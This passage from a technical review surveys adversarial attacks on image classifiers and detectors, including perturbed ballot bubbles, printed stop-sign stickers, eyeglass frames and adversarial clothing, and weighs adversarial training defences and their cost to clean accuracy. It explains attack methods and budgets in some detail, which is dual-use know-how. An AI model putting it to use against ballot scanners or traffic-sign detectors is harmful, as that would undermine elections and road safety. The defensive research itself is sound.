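|---|---|---|---|---|
| l∞, 16/255 | 50.0% / 58.3% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 50.0% / 54.0% |
| l1, 20 | 50.0% / 60.3% | 50.0% / 70.8% | 0% / 97.1% | 49.9% / 50.1% |
| l2, 2 | 50.0% / 55.2% | 0% / 94.6% | 0% / 98.9% | 49.8% / 50.3% |
| One pixel | 100% / 100% | 88.9% / 100% | 99.8% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| 20 pixels, each by up to 64/255 | 100% / 96.0% | 53.7% / 100% | 50.0% / 100% | 99.7% / 91.9% |
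| One pixel, limited by nearby contrast | 100% / 100% | 50.0% / 99.9% | 55.8% / 97.5% | 93.0% / 96.3% |

CaiT had the highest clean accuracy on denoised prints (99.4%) but the lowest robust accuracy. It scored 50.1% under the l1 attack, probably because it read all 500 filled bubbles correctly but only one of the 500 attacked blanks.

That result may overstate the threat from an unnoticeable attack, because the l1 budget of 20 was the panel's most common choice across all four classifiers, and attacks on different classifiers look different. For the attacks on CaiT, five of the six experts chose an l1 budget of 4 and the sixth chose 2. At a budget of 4, CaiT's printed robust accuracy was 74.6%, which would mean it misread about half of the blank bubbles. This objection applies less to the l2 result, because four of the six experts chose a budget of at least 2 for CaiT, and a budget of 2 reduced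 its accuracy to 50.3%.

VGG-16 and ResNet-20 were more robust, but a slightly larger change was enough to fool them. When the l2 budget rose from 2 to 3, accuracy on printed images fell from 94.6% to 62.6% for VGG-16 and from 98.9% to 81.6% for ResNet-20. At a budget of 5, both scored about 51%.

Small differences between scores on printed images mean little. VGG-16 labelled 97.2% of unattacked scans correctly but 100% of scans with an l∞ attack, even though an attack shouldn't improve accuracy. CaiT scored about 91% under the 20-pixel attack whether each pixel could change by 4 levels or by 64, so the attack probably didn't cause most of its errors.

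The two ballot studies agree better than their headline figures suggest. The 2025 scores are for blank bubbles only, while the 2026 scores include filled ones. If the classifiers read every filled bubble correctly in 2026, the scores for attacked blanks at a budget of 16/255 compare as follows:

| Classifier | 2025 | 2026, estimated |
|---|---|---|
| SVM | 0% | 17% |
| CaiT | 14% | 8% |
| ResNet-20 | 96% | 100% |
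| VGG-16 | 100% | 100% |

The SVM and CaiT were vulnerable both times, while ResNet-20 and VGG-16 were robust both times, even though the second team retrained the classifiers and used a different printer, scanner and denoiser. The choice of classifier seems to matter a great deal, although nobody has explained why these designs differ in robustness. Size alone doesn't explain it, because the SVM has about 2,000 parameters and CaiT has 57 million, and the two robust classifiers fall in between.

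### Why do attacks rank differently on paper?

The l2 and l∞ attacks were the most effective on screen in 2026. On printed images, the l1 attack was the most effective against every classifier except the SVM, against which the l2 attack worked best.

Part of the reason is that the l∞, l1 and l2 attacks all reduced ResNet-20's accuracy to 0% on screen, so the digital test could not show which of them were stronger than necessary. Suppose a classifier changes its label when a score passes 10, and one attack raises the score from 0 to 11 while another raises it from 0 to 30. Both succeed on screen, but if printing halves each attack's effect, only the stronger one still works.

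The attacks also distribute their changes differently. An l∞ budget of 16/255 allows every pixel to change slightly, which in the earlier halftone example adds two or three dots to each pixel. These extra dots resemble ordinary printing noise, which the denoiser has learned to remove. The l1 attack tends to concentrate its changes in a small area, and the resulting dark marks should survive the printer and denoiser better.

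An attack's strength depends on the total change it makes to the image as well as on how concentrated that change is. In l1 norm, the one-pixel attack can change the image by at most 1, and the 20-pixel attack by at most 20 × 64/255, or about 5, which is a quarter of the l1 attack's budget. These small budgets could explain why attacks on a few pixels were so weak when printed. The ranking therefore depends on both the kind of attack and the budgets the panel chose.

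This explanation fits the VGG-16 results well. The model's accuracy on printed images was 100% under the widely spread l∞ attack, 94.6% under l2 and 70.8% under l1. The explanation does not fit the SVM results, where l1 was the weakest of the three attacks, though only by about five points. A linear model sums the weighted values of all pixels, so many faint changes can add up to a large effect even if printing damages each one.

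Kamal and colleagues tested a simpler explanation, that the most successful attacks are the ones a printer reproduces most accurately. They compared each printed perturbation with its digital original using three measures of similarity, and none of them predicted success. The one-pixel attack had the smallest average error (0.054, compared with 0.069 for the l1 attack) and the highest structural similarity (0.48, compared with 0.42), but it hardly ever worked. These measures give equal weight to all parts of a perturbation, while the classifier's decision may depend on only a few of them.

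Resizing an image, like printing it, can remove a perturbation. Twins takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, but the printed bubbles are 40 by 50. When Mahmood and colleagues attacked the large images, shrank them for printing and enlarged them again, most of the perturbation disappeared. They solved this by attacking the small image and including the enlargement in the gradient calculation. Xu and colleagues still identify distortion from printing as the main obstacle.

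A developer who followed the digital ranking would train VGG-16 on l∞ or l2 attacks, but the printed l∞ attack caused no errors at the panel's budget. Training on l1 attacks seems more relevant to a printed ballot, though the developer would probably need to train on several kinds of attack.

### Resisting distortion and resisting attack

A classifier can handle blur, noise and dull colours very well and still be easy to attack. *Beyond Lp Norms* (Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang, 2021) measured how well the same classifier handled such changes and resisted attacks, using only digital images.

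The researchers studied 24 transformations in five groups: geometric changes, random noise, blur, changes in brightness or contrast, and weather such as fog. Several of these resemble parts of a print-and-scan channel, though the list does not include halftoning or ink spread. For each test image, they tried 50 random settings of a transformation and kept the one that caused the largest error. This test is demanding because a classifier that mislabels an image under just 2% of settings has a 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, chance of getting all 50 right.

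The team used a much simpler training method, applying one randomly chosen transformation, at a random strength, to each image at every step. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, average robust accuracy across the 24 transformations rose from 21.4% to 50.0%, and clean accuracy rose from 68.4% to 71.8%. The comparison classifier had trained without any augmentation, which is unusual, so a typical classifier would probably gain less.

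On a ten-class version of ImageNet, training on the worst of ten random transformation settings gave about the same clean and robust accuracy as training on a single random one, but took six times as much computation.

The protection carried over only partly to transformations missing from training. An ImageNet classifier trained on a single transformation gained an average of 6 to 20 percentage points in robust accuracy against others in the same group, depending on the group. Against transformations from other groups, the average change was close to zero. Training on geometric changes, noise, blur or weather lowered robustness to changes in brightness and contrast by 2 to 6 points. A developer who simulates a printer's blur but not its effect on brightness therefore can't assume the classifier will be robust to both.

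Training on all 24 transformations gave no protection against a small perturbation. A classifier trained this way on the ten-class set had a robust accuracy of 0% under an l∞ attack with a budget of 2/255.

The likely reason is that the attacker has so many choices. A single number describes a rotation, so a few hundred random angles cover nearly every possibility. A perturbation of a 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 numbers, one for each colour value, so random training images will almost never include the combination that an attacker finds by following the gradient.

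In the 2025 ballot tests on real paper, a denoiser trained on ordinary prints likewise learned to undo the printer's distortions but did not stop most of the attacks on CaiT at 16/255.

Sehwag and colleagues then added l∞ perturbations to the training mixture. Robust accuracy against l∞ attacks rose to 64%, while robustness to the transformations fell by only 1% to 5%. One network can therefore learn to resist both, at least in digital images. But each training image appears to have had either a transformation or a perturbation. A printed attack has both, and the attacker can choose the perturbation to suit the distortion.

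## Does adversarial training stop printed patches and stickers?

Adversarial training can make stickers much less effective if the model is trained on sticker attacks. Training on faint changes over the whole image gives weaker protection, and it sometimes makes a model easier to fool with a sticker. In all the experiments below, researchers trained models on patches added to images by software, and only a few tested the trained models on printed patches.

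### Why training on faint changes may not help

Suppose an image has 100 pixels close to mid-grey, and a classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. The label is correct as long as the total stays above zero. A faint attack can change every pixel by up to 8 levels. A sticker covers only five pixels but can change each by up to about 127 levels, enough to make it black or white.

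| | Classifier A: weight 1 on all 100 pixels | Classifier B: weight 10 on five neighbouring pixels, 0 elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Score before the attack | 700 | 700 |
| Largest drop from a faint attack | 100 × 8 = 800 | 5 × 10 × 8 = 400 |
| Largest drop from a sticker | 5 × 127 = 635 | 5 × 10 × 127 = 6,350 |

The faint attack fools only A, and the sticker fools only B. Adversarial training on faint changes would favour B, because many small changes do less damage when most pixels have no weight. But B's weight is then concentrated in a few pixels, which a sticker can cover.

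Training on faint changes leaves real networks vulnerable to patches. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* reports a digital test of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Patches covering 10% of the image produced the attacker's chosen label on 24% to 84% of images, depending on the label.

### Eyeglass frames and stop signs

In 2019, Wu and colleagues tested standard defences against two attacks that other researchers had carried out with real prints. In one, the attacker wears spectacle frames with a printed pattern that fools a face-recognition system. The other uses the Stop-sign stickers of Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018).

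Wu and colleagues did not print anything. They started from photographs of real faces and signs and added the frames or stickers with software. Each attack solves this problem:

max over δ of L(f(x + M · δ), y)

M is a mask that equals 1 at pixels the attacker may change and 0 elsewhere. The frames covered 6.5% of a face image. The attack adjusted the colours inside the mask to raise the loss L, for up to 300 steps on faces and 1,000 on signs.

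The face classifier distinguished ten people and labelled 98.9% of test images correctly without an attack. The most robust version produced by ordinary adversarial training used a budget of 8/255. It labelled fewer than 40% of images correctly under strong frame attacks and fewer than 70% without an attack. Raising the budget gradually during training preserved more accuracy on unattacked images but made the classifier less robust.

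Randomised smoothing did worse, with accuracy below 20% even under fairly weak frame attacks. This defence adds random noise to many copies of an image (1,000 in these tests), classifies each copy, and outputs the most common label.

Wu and colleagues confirmed that the training worked against the kind of attack it used by testing the same kinds of classifier with faint changes. A face classifier trained with budgets rising to 8/255 still labelled 69% of images correctly under a 20-step attack of that size, while an undefended one labelled none correctly. But those faint changes were too different from a pair of printed frames for the protection to carry over.

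### Training on the worst rectangle

Wu and colleagues replaced the faint training attack with a "rectangular occlusion attack", in which the attacker puts one rectangle of a fixed size anywhere in the image and chooses its contents. The rectangle measured 100 × 50 or 70 × 70 pixels on faces, about 10% of the image, and 10 × 5 or 7 × 7 pixels on the much smaller sign images, about 5%.

The attack has two stages:

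1. **Placement.** Slide a plain grey rectangle across the image, five pixels at a time for faces and two for signs. Calculate the loss at each position and keep the position where it is highest.
2. **Pixel optimisation.** Run PGD on the pixels inside the rectangle, usually for 30 or 50 steps. Each pixel may change by up to 127.5 levels, which is enough to turn mid-grey into black or white.

A 100 × 50 rectangle has 875 possible positions inside a 224 × 224 face image at this spacing. Running 30 steps of PGD at each one would take 26,250 forward-backward passes per image. Searching with a grey rectangle instead takes 875 forward passes, followed by one run of PGD. This is an approximation, because the worst position for a grey rectangle may not be the worst for an optimised one.

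A faster version calculates the gradient of the loss for the whole image, adds up the squared gradients inside each possible rectangle, and tries the grey rectangle only at the 30 positions with the highest totals (10 for signs).

Training then proceeds as usual, with the rectangles in place of faint perturbations. The resulting face classifiers resisted the eyeglass frames much better than the earlier defences, although frames are not rectangular. On signs, the best version of each method gave these results:

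| Defence | Clean accuracy, all signs | Stop signs, 10-step sticker attack | Stop signs, 1,000-step sticker attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 42.5% | 25% |
| Adversarial training on faint changes | 97.0% | 57.5% | 42.5% |
| Randomised smoothing | 98.2% | 70% | 62.5% |
| Training on rectangles, full search | 92.5% | 92% | 90.5% |
| Training on rectangles, faster search | 95.8% | 85% | 84% |

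The 90.5% is somewhat inflated because it is the best result from 16 combinations of rectangle shape, search method and number of steps. The test also used only 40 Stop signs. But the worst of the 16 combinations scored 71%, well above randomised smoothing, so the advantage does not depend on choosing the right settings.

A third test used Brown and colleagues' adversarial patch, again added digitally. The attackers optimised one patch to work on many faces and placed it at random. The percentages below are accuracies for patches of different sizes relative to the image.

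| Defence | No patch | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 80.7% | 41.2% | 19.4% | 9.8% | 5.8% |
| Adversarial training on faint changes | 94.2% | 48.3% | 34.4% | 28.9% | 23.5% | 19.0% |
| Randomised smoothing | 98.8% | 62.0% | 36.3% | 33.8% | 24.7% | 16.0% |
| Training on 100 × 50 rectangles | 99.3% | 98.7% | 97.8% | 97.2% | 81.2% | 24.2% |

Training on faint changes made the face classifier considerably more vulnerable to the smallest patch, as in the example with classifiers A and B. But on traffic signs, it raised accuracy under a 5% patch from 75.9% to 86.9%.

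Training on rectangles gave strong protection up to 1.5 times the size used in training, but very little at 2.5 times. A developer therefore has to decide before training how large a sticker the classifier should withstand.

Wu and colleagues consider their results a lower bound on robustness to real stickers, since a printed attack also has to still work when the viewpoint changes. That is plausible for the attack itself, but printing and recapture can also cause errors when no attack is present, and the team did not measure those.

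### Patches on real street scenes

*REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023) is a more realistic digital test. It contains 14,651 traffic signs in 8,433 street photographs, with measurements that let software draw a patch on each sign as a camera might have recorded it.

For the first, geometric measurement, software traces the sign's outline, finds four reference points and calculates how to tilt and stretch a flat patch to match the sign. Triangular signs have only three points, so their patches get a simpler transformation. People checked every sign and corrected mistakes.

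The second measurement is lighting. If P is a pixel value in the patch, its value in the scene is:

P_relit = αP + β

Here β is the 20th percentile of the sign's pixel values, and α is the gap between the 20th and 80th percentiles. If a sign in shade has percentiles of 0.1 and 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale, α is 0.4 and β is 0.1, so a white patch pixel becomes 0.5 and a black one becomes 0.1. This preserves the patch's pattern but reduces its contrast by 60%.

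To check the rendering, the team took 44 pairs of photographs of real signs, with and without a patch. The rendered colours typically differed from the photographed ones by 0.11, or about 28 levels out of 255. These were the only real patches in the study, as the attacks and the training both used rendered ones. The two transformations do not include halftone dots or a printer's limited range of colours.

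The team trained three object detectors on patches that a five-step PGD attack optimised for each individual sign. In the main test, a white-box attacker used five example images to design one patch for each type of sign. The table shows the share of signs each detector missed or mislabelled, first without adversarial training and then with it.

| Patch size | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
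| No patch | 4.3% → 3.1% | 18.5% → 21.0% | 14.1% → 9.4% |
| 10 × 10 inches | 15.4% → 3.8% | 33.7% → 22.5% | 32.0% → 1.8% |
| 10 × 20 inches | 22.4% → 6.1% | 42.7% → 27.1% | 35.4% → 1.2% |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | 50.0% → 13.9% | 72.8% → 57.7% | 62.8% → 3.6% |

Adversarial training almost cancelled the effect of the smallest patch. It helped YOLOF much less against the largest patch, which is about the size of those used in earlier attacks on real Stop signs. Hingun and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may be enough in practice because patches this large are easy to notice. Their argument depends on somebody looking at the sign and recognising the patch as an attack.

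It is unclear whether adversarial training makes detectors worse on unattacked signs. According to the study's conclusion, it lowers mean average precision (mAP) by about five points. mAP is a score out of 100 that is higher when a detector finds more objects and makes fewer false detections. In the main results, however, mAP rose for all three detectors: from 72.9 to 73.3 for Faster R-CNN, from 54.8 to 55.0 for YOLOF and from 68.2 to 74.2 for DINO.

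Oddly, after adversarial training, DINO missed fewer signs with a patch than without one. It may have learned to treat a patch as evidence of a sign. The team tried stronger attacks in case the original ones had been too weak. Patches optimised for each sign succeeded on 16% of signs with Faster R-CNN, 28% with YOLOF and 3% with DINO. The researchers still call their confidence in the result tentative.

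The defence looked much stronger when the test images were realistic. With a 10 × 10 inch patch, 43.9% of attacks on the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN succeeded on computer-drawn signs pasted onto a background, compared with 5.1% on real scenes. Lighting accounted for much of this difference. Without the lighting step, attacks lowered the undefended YOLOF's mAP by a further 17 points.

### Combining patches with faint changes

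Detectors make sticker training more expensive because one image can contain many objects, each with its own possible sticker. Repeating Wu and colleagues' search for every object would multiply the computation. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, avoid this by using gradients that training has to calculate anyway:

1. Choose a random square near the centre of an object's box. If the box is square, the patch covers 16% of it.
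2. Divide the patch into 64 smaller squares and keep the 32 with the largest gradients, where changes should do the most damage.
3. Change the pixels in those squares by up to 64/255.
4. Add a faint perturbation of up to 4/255 over the whole image.

Each object has a 50% chance of getting a patch, so that the detector also learns from unpatched objects. The method uses Shafahi and colleagues' "free" training to save time. Training Faster R-CNN took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for training against faint changes alone.

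Li and colleagues tested the detectors on people carrying a digital patch and on computer-rendered people in adversarial clothing. In every case, the attacker optimised the pattern against the defended detector. The scores below are average precision (AP) for finding people, out of 100.

| Training of Faster R-CNN | No attack | Patch | Clothing, free pattern | Clothing, camouflage pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
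| Ordinary | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Faint changes only | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Here, training on faint changes helped against patches, but training on square patches alone did not. Its scores were 35.4, 1.6 and 0.8, about the same as with no defence. Wu and colleagues succeeded by training on rectangles alone, but they searched for damaging positions and optimised each rectangle for dozens of steps. The free method makes one small update at a time, and PBCAT's patches can change pixels by at most a quarter of the range. Weaker training attacks could explain the difference, though neither team tested this.

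Training with larger patches did not help against adversarial clothing, which covers most of a person. When Li and colleagues doubled the patch's width, AP fell from 50.8 to 24.6 against the free clothing pattern and from 78.3 to 63.4 against the ordinary patch. They suspect that such large patches hide too much of the object for the detector to learn from it. A faint perturbation can cover the whole person without hiding them.

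The benefit also varies between detectors. Under the patch attack, DN-DETR's AP rose from 2.4 with ordinary training to 56.3 with PBCAT. FCOS's AP rose only from 53.9 to 58.0, and training on faint changes alone reduced it to 29.9.

### Training on a fixed collection of patches

A simpler method is to optimise a few patches in advance, train the detector on them, and repeat. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) did this for five rounds with the detector YOLOv10 in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*. During training, each person in an image had a 25% chance of getting a patch. After each round, the team designed new patches against the newly trained detector. All training and testing was digital, with no printed patches.

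The training barely lowered AP on unattacked images, from 0.59 to 0.58 on a 0-to-1 scale, but new patches still worked. In the simplest version, with one patch per round, optimised patches lowered AP by an average of 0.10 more than plain grey patches of the same size. Using three patches per round and keeping the old ones in the training set helped, but the detectors still recovered only part of the lost performance.

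Bayer and colleagues conclude that adversarial training alone is not enough. Their results more directly show that a fixed collection of attacks becomes outdated, as in the earlier two-pixel example. Each patch took about three and a half hours to optimise, so a much larger collection would be slow to build.

### Tests with real prints

*ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tests a related defence against printed patches attached to car roofs. It uses YOLOv3 to detect cars in images from a camera high above a side street. Only 780 training images were available from the site. The team also tried adversarial training but found it very unstable and left it out of the comparison.

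ARMOR instead puts patches of random pixels on the cars during training. In a second phase, it also blacks out everything outside the cars' boxes, so the detector has to rely on the cars themselves. A final phase uses complete images again, because the detector might otherwise learn that anything not blacked out is a car.

The table shows the detector's average confidence that a car is present. A car normally counts as detected above 0.5.

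| Training | No patch | Digital patch | Printed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No images from this site | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Ordinary training on site images | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| ARMOR | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

The attacker who made these patches knew the original detector but not the defence. Digital patches designed against ARMOR itself reduced its confidence to 0.62, and to 0.48 after the team improved the attack.

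Random patches account for only part of the protection. Against digital attacks designed for each version of the detector, they raised the detector's confidence from 0.14 to 0.25, and blacking out the background raised it to 0.59. The defence also handles motion blur poorly. Blur lowered ARMOR's confidence on unpatched cars to 0.65, while the ordinarily trained detector's stayed at 0.95.

The printed patches were no weaker than the digital ones in this test. Wu et al. and Li et al. both assume that physical attacks are weaker than digital ones, and both report scores only for digital attacks. The comparison is rough because the scenes were not identical, but it suggests the assumption needs checking for each system.

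The other tests with real prints used clothing. Li and colleagues ran their detector on four videos of people in printed adversarial clothing, and it found the people in most frames, but the team gave no scores. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* reports scores for Faster R-CNN on 192 video frames for each of two clothing patterns. The undefended detector had an AP of 0.2 on one pattern and 5.9 on the other. A detector trained only on faint digital changes scored 99.0 and 100 on the same patterns.

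That is a large improvement for a defence that involved neither patches nor printing, but the clothes' designers had targeted an undefended detector. When attackers optimised rendered clothing against the defended detector, its AP was 29.1 and 39.6. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) describes printed clothes that defeat several defences at once.

A broader comparison on real prints would help separate the effect of training from that of an uninformed attacker. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* comes closest, with 30 kinds of printed patch photographed at several distances, angles and light levels. It covers 11 defences, but most try to find and remove the patch, and it classes none as adversarial training.

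## What does the defence cost on ordinary images?

The defence can raise or lower accuracy on unattacked images, depending on whether they are digital originals or recaptured prints. Training on prints tends to raise accuracy on unattacked recaptures but can lower it on digital originals. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on digital originals, and nobody appears to have measured its effect on unattacked recaptures. All the benchmark figures below are for digital images.

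### Which clean accuracy?

Some invented figures show why the distinction matters:

| Training | Digital originals | Clean recaptures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 88% |
| With print-and-scan augmentation | 97% | 95% |
| With augmentation and adversarial training | 94% | 92% |

A ballot counter never receives a digital original, so only the last column matters to the people who run it. In that column, the full defence is four points more accurate than ordinary training. But augmentation alone reaches 95%, so adding adversarial training lowers accuracy by three points. Comparing the full defence only with ordinary training would hide this loss.

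The first step in the table is realistic, since the 2025 ballot denoiser also helped on prints while slightly lowering one classifier's accuracy on digital bubbles. But accuracy on original images doesn't always fall. Sehwag and colleagues' random distortions raised it on ImageNet.

### How much does adversarial training cost?

Papers on adversarial training usually report a defended model's accuracy on ordinary images without saying what an undefended model would score. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) provided this comparison for all 186 defended models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with a standard set of four strong attacks called AutoAttack. For 90 of the models, Bunzel found a published accuracy for an undefended model with exactly the same architecture.

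The table gives the average loss for those 90 and the scores of a leading defended model on each test. CIFAR-100 has small photographs in 100 classes.

| Test and budget | Average clean accuracy lost | Leading model, clean | Leading model, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l∞ 8/255 | 7.9 points | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 4.0 points | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100, l∞ 8/255 | 14.0 points | 75.2% | 42.7% |
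| ImageNet, l∞ 4/255 | 8.5 points | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The top l2 and ImageNet models both use an add-on called MeanSparse, and their reported robust accuracy may be slightly too high. On CIFAR-10 with an l∞ budget, RobustBench lists a MeanSparse model that scored 75.3% under AutoAttack but 73.1% under an attack better suited to it. The average accuracy losses are also approximate, because the scores for undefended models come from different papers with different training recipes.

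Accuracy on ordinary images falls further as the perturbation budget used in training grows. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with several budgets and attacked each trained version with the budget used to train it. Without adversarial training, the network's accuracy was 92.2% on clean images and 1% or less under attack at every budget reported.

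| l∞ budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.6% | 69.9% |
| 4/255 | 86.5% | 57.8% |
| 8/255 | 79.6% | 41.9% |

Newer methods do much better at 8/255, but the drop in clean accuracy at larger perturbation budgets still matters for printing because people tolerate larger changes on paper than on screen. Doubling the budget to cover printed attacks that people wouldn't notice will probably reduce clean accuracy further, unless the print-and-scan channel first removes much of each perturbation.

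Adding unattacked images to the training set recovers some of the lost clean accuracy. When half of each training batch was unattacked, clean accuracy at 8/255 rose from 79.6% to 84.7%, while robust accuracy fell from 41.9% to 37.6%.

A stronger training attack can also lower clean accuracy far more than it raises robust accuracy. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) compares two versions of a recent method, ReBAT, on CIFAR-10. The second version, which raises the perturbation budget to 10/255 partway through training, had a clean accuracy of 77.6%, compared with 82.1% for the first. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was only slightly higher, at 50.9% compared with 50.7%.

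### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues argue that some of this loss of accuracy on ordinary images may be unavoidable. They describe a simple task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and very robust, even with unlimited training data.

Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features:

- The first feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
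- Each of the other d features comes from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

Let p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. The first feature alone gives the right label 95% of the time, while a single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Its mean is three standard deviations from zero, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training therefore favours the weak features.

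An attacker who can change every feature by up to ε = 0.06 (2η) hardly affects x₁, which is always 1 or −1. But the attacker can shift all the weak features by 0.06 towards the wrong label, which moves their mean from 0.03y to −0.03y. A classifier that uses only the average of the weak features is then right 0.1% of the time.

A cleverer combination of the features can't avoid the problem. Take 1,000 unattacked examples and a classifier with 99% clean accuracy:

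1. The first feature is right in 950 examples and wrong in 50. In those 50, it points to one label while the weak features follow the pattern of the other.
2. The classifier can make at most 10 errors. It must therefore go against the first feature in at least 40 of the 50 conflicts, and can follow it in at most 10, or 20%.
3. The attack reverses the weak features in every example. The 950 examples in which the first feature is right now look like the earlier conflicts.
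4. The classifier can't tell the two situations apart, so it still follows the first feature at most 20% of the time. It labels at most 190 of the 950 correctly.
5. In the other 50 examples, every feature now points to the wrong label. To get any of these right, the classifier would have to go against all its evidence, which would cost it more on unattacked examples than it gained here.

Robust accuracy is therefore at most 190 in 1,000, or 19%. In general, if a classifier's clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then:

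robust accuracy ≤ p/(1 − p) × δ

At 99% clean accuracy, robust accuracy is therefore at most 0.95/0.05 × 1% = 19%. At 96% clean accuracy, the limit rises to 76%. A classifier that uses only the first feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy, so giving up four points of clean accuracy can raise robust accuracy from at most 19% to 95%. The theorem applies to any classifier, including non-linear ones, if p is at least 0.5 and below 1, and ε is at least 2η.

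The conflict is smaller when the attacker is weaker. If ε is 0.01, the attack reduces the mean of the weak features only to 0.02y. Their average is then centred two standard deviations from zero, so it still gives the right label 97.7% of the time.

There is some evidence that real classifiers rely on weak features. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels with little connection to the label, while adversarial training did not. Leaving those pixels out of ordinary training also made the classifier more robust, but less accurate on clean images.

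This suggests that adversarial training could reduce accuracy less on recaptures than on digital originals. If the weak features are fine textures, printing and scanning may already have blurred them, so a classifier for prints could not have relied on them. Nobody appears to have tested this.

### Well-separated classes need not force a trade-off

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) reply in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real images differ from this example. The classes were far apart in the image collections they checked, whereas the two classes in the example overlap because a normal distribution gives some probability to every value.

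They measured distance with the l∞ norm, the largest difference in any one pixel. In CIFAR-10, the two closest training images from different classes are 0.212 apart on a 0-to-1 scale, or about 54 levels out of 255. Attacks are usually allowed to change each pixel by at most 8 levels. They found similar results for handwritten digits, house numbers and a subset of ImageNet after removing a few noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels.

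If every pair of classes is at least 2r apart, a classifier that chooses the class containing the nearest possible image is perfectly accurate and resists every attack smaller than r. Suppose a cat picture is 54 levels from the nearest possible dog picture, and an attacker changes it by 8 levels. The changed picture is at most 8 levels from a cat picture and at least 54 − 8 = 46 from any dog picture, so the classifier still chooses "cat".

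This shows that the trade-off is avoidable when classes are truly separated, but it doesn't give developers a way to train such a classifier. Applying the rule requires knowing every image that could belong to each class, and a training set contains only a sample of them. Separation in l∞ is also easy to achieve, since two different photographs nearly always have at least one pixel with very different values.

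Another objection, from *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018), is that the attack in the simple task does not produce proper adversarial examples. The attack makes the weak features match the wrong label so well that they outweigh the reliable one, so the altered example is usually more typical of the wrong class. By that standard, the attacker has changed the correct label instead of fooling the classifier.

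It is less clear that printed images are well separated. If two images differ only in one pixel, by 54 levels, a blur that keeps half of each pixel's value reduces the difference to 27 levels. The guarantee would then cover attacks only up to 13 levels, below the 16 that the election-security panel considered unnoticeable on paper. Ballots are harder still, because a lightly pencilled bubble may look much like a blank one. Nobody appears to have measured the distance between classes after printing.

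### What has reduced the cost?

Yang and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy on ordinary images to current training methods, which produce networks that do much better on training images than on new ones. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network labelled about 93% of attacked training images correctly, but only 44% of attacked test images. On unattacked images, its accuracy was 99.8% for the training set and 83.5% for the test set.

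**Weighting.** A method called TRADES lets the developer choose how much clean accuracy to give up. It minimises:

E[ L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ of D(f(x), f(x + δ)) ]

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unattacked image. In the second, D measures how much the attack changes the classifier's output, and β sets how heavily to penalise that change. To compare a clean recapture with an attacked one, a developer could replace x with t(x) and x + δ with t(x + δ), where t is the print-and-scan channel.

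Yang and colleagues tried three values of β. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under ten-step PGD, which is weaker than AutoAttack.

| Training | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | ImageNet subset, ε ≈ 1.3/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% / 0% | 93.5% / 7.9% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 85.0% / 43.7% | 92.3% / 79.9% |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 85.6% / 46.6% | 90.8% / 82.3% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.5% / 48.6% | 88.9% / 82.1% |

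On the ImageNet subset, setting β to 1 gave most of the robustness and lowered clean accuracy by about one point. Raising β from 3 to 6 lowered clean accuracy by almost two more points without improving robustness. The best setting therefore depends on the task, and a developer has to test several.

A large enough network can almost eliminate the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy on a simple task. On handwritten digits with a perturbation budget of 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale, TRADES with β = 6 lowered a small network's clean accuracy from 99.2% to 97.5%. On a larger network, clean accuracy was 99.5% with ordinary training and 99.6% with TRADES, and TRADES raised robust accuracy from 86.0% to 98.7%. Ballot bubbles are also small greyscale images with few classes, but stray and partial marks make them harder to classify.

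Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, is a common way to improve results on new images. On photographs of house numbers, it raised the clean accuracy of a network trained with TRADES (β = 3) from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%.

**More data.** The CIFAR-10 model with 93.7% clean accuracy and 73.7% robust accuracy was trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images, and the best CIFAR-100 model on RobustBench used 50 million. The standard training set has 50,000 real images. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) lists unlabelled images as another source of extra data. This could suit ballots. Kamal and colleagues mention a collection of ballot images from Humboldt County that they couldn't use for ordinary training because it has no labels.

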